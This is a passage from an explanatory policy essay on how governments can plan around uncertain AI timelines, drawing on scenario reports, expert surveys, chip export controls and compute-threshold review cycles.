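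The delay between capability and adoption also varies considerably by field. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical AI often takes another three to five years to come into use after it matches doctors in research, because hospitals have to obtain approval, fit it into their routines and train staff. A health ministry and a cybersecurity agency that accept the same forecast could therefore sensibly choose different dates for their rules.

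The four scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) assign them no probabilities and consider the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. The British Government Office for Science also gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, which range from slow progress with limited disruption to a "take-off" in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These scenarios assume no new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a proposed policy to each one and ask what would change. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published five more scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), also designed for decisions under deep uncertainty.

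Leaving out probabilities stops officials from mistaking a guess for a measurement. But it makes Ord's first mistake easier to make, because an official can choose the scenario that suits an existing plan and say that experts consider it plausible. Without probabilities, a finance ministry also can't calculate how much an early start is worth. A separate panel could assign probabilities to the scenarios. The economists described earlier did this for three similar scenarios, and on average they gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance.

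Official reports also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited experts who gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026. Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025, and their scenario in which AI plateaus at about its level then has already proved wrong, although progress could still stall at today's higher level. The UK office developed its first scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025. Governments could keep the scenarios and update the evidence behind them every few months.

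### When the average fits nobody

Another difficulty is that experts can split into two groups with few people in between. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, collected between April and June 2026, to a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The survey asked what the world would look like in 2035, not when transformative AI would arrive. Of the respondents, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI, and 54% expected dozens. Only 10% gave answers near the middle of the scale.

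A policy designed for the average answer would therefore fit a world that few respondents expect. The choice between licensing and resilience depends heavily on which side is right, because a regulator can inspect three developers much more easily than dozens. Answers differed by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting power over advanced AI to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The percentages do not represent experts worldwide, because most respondents lived in North America and the organizers contacted members of the council and a related network.

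The respondents agreed more about government. Brandt and Segal found that more than 80% expected little coherence in how countries govern AI, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with it. Slow institutions make an early start more urgent because measures take longer than planned. Even if work began today, the chance that the emergency plan would be too late would rise from 2% to 11% under the linear pool if it took three years to prepare instead of one.

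Brandt and Segal write in a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results show only that more than 70% think such an accident would make governance more coherent. Either way, a government could draft emergency laws now rather than in the weeks after an accident.

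### Policies that already depend on a date

Some policies make sense only if transformative AI arrives in part of the forecast range, though few specify a date. US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China are a clear example. Ord notes that the restrictions give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and that by 2035 it will have had 13 years to get good at it. The White House considered this effect when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines.

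Suppose the controls help the United States if AI arrives within eight years and hurt it if AI arrives later. The three experts' linear pool gives a 29% chance of arrival within eight years, so the controls are worthwhile only if the benefit in the early case is at least 2.4 times the harm in the late one. Under the median curve, the chance is 18% and the benefit must be at least 4.6 times the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the controls as a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, but doubt that the controls do much to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. A government that keeps the controls should decide in advance what evidence of Chinese progress would lead it to change them.

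The pace of progress also affects rules that apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that AI training becomes two to six times more efficient each year. Developers could therefore reach a given ability with a tenth of the computing power after 3.3 years at the slower rate, or after about 15 months at the faster one. A regulator who reviews the threshold every five years would be too slow in both cases, while a yearly review would keep the threshold within a factor of six of the computing power needed for that ability.
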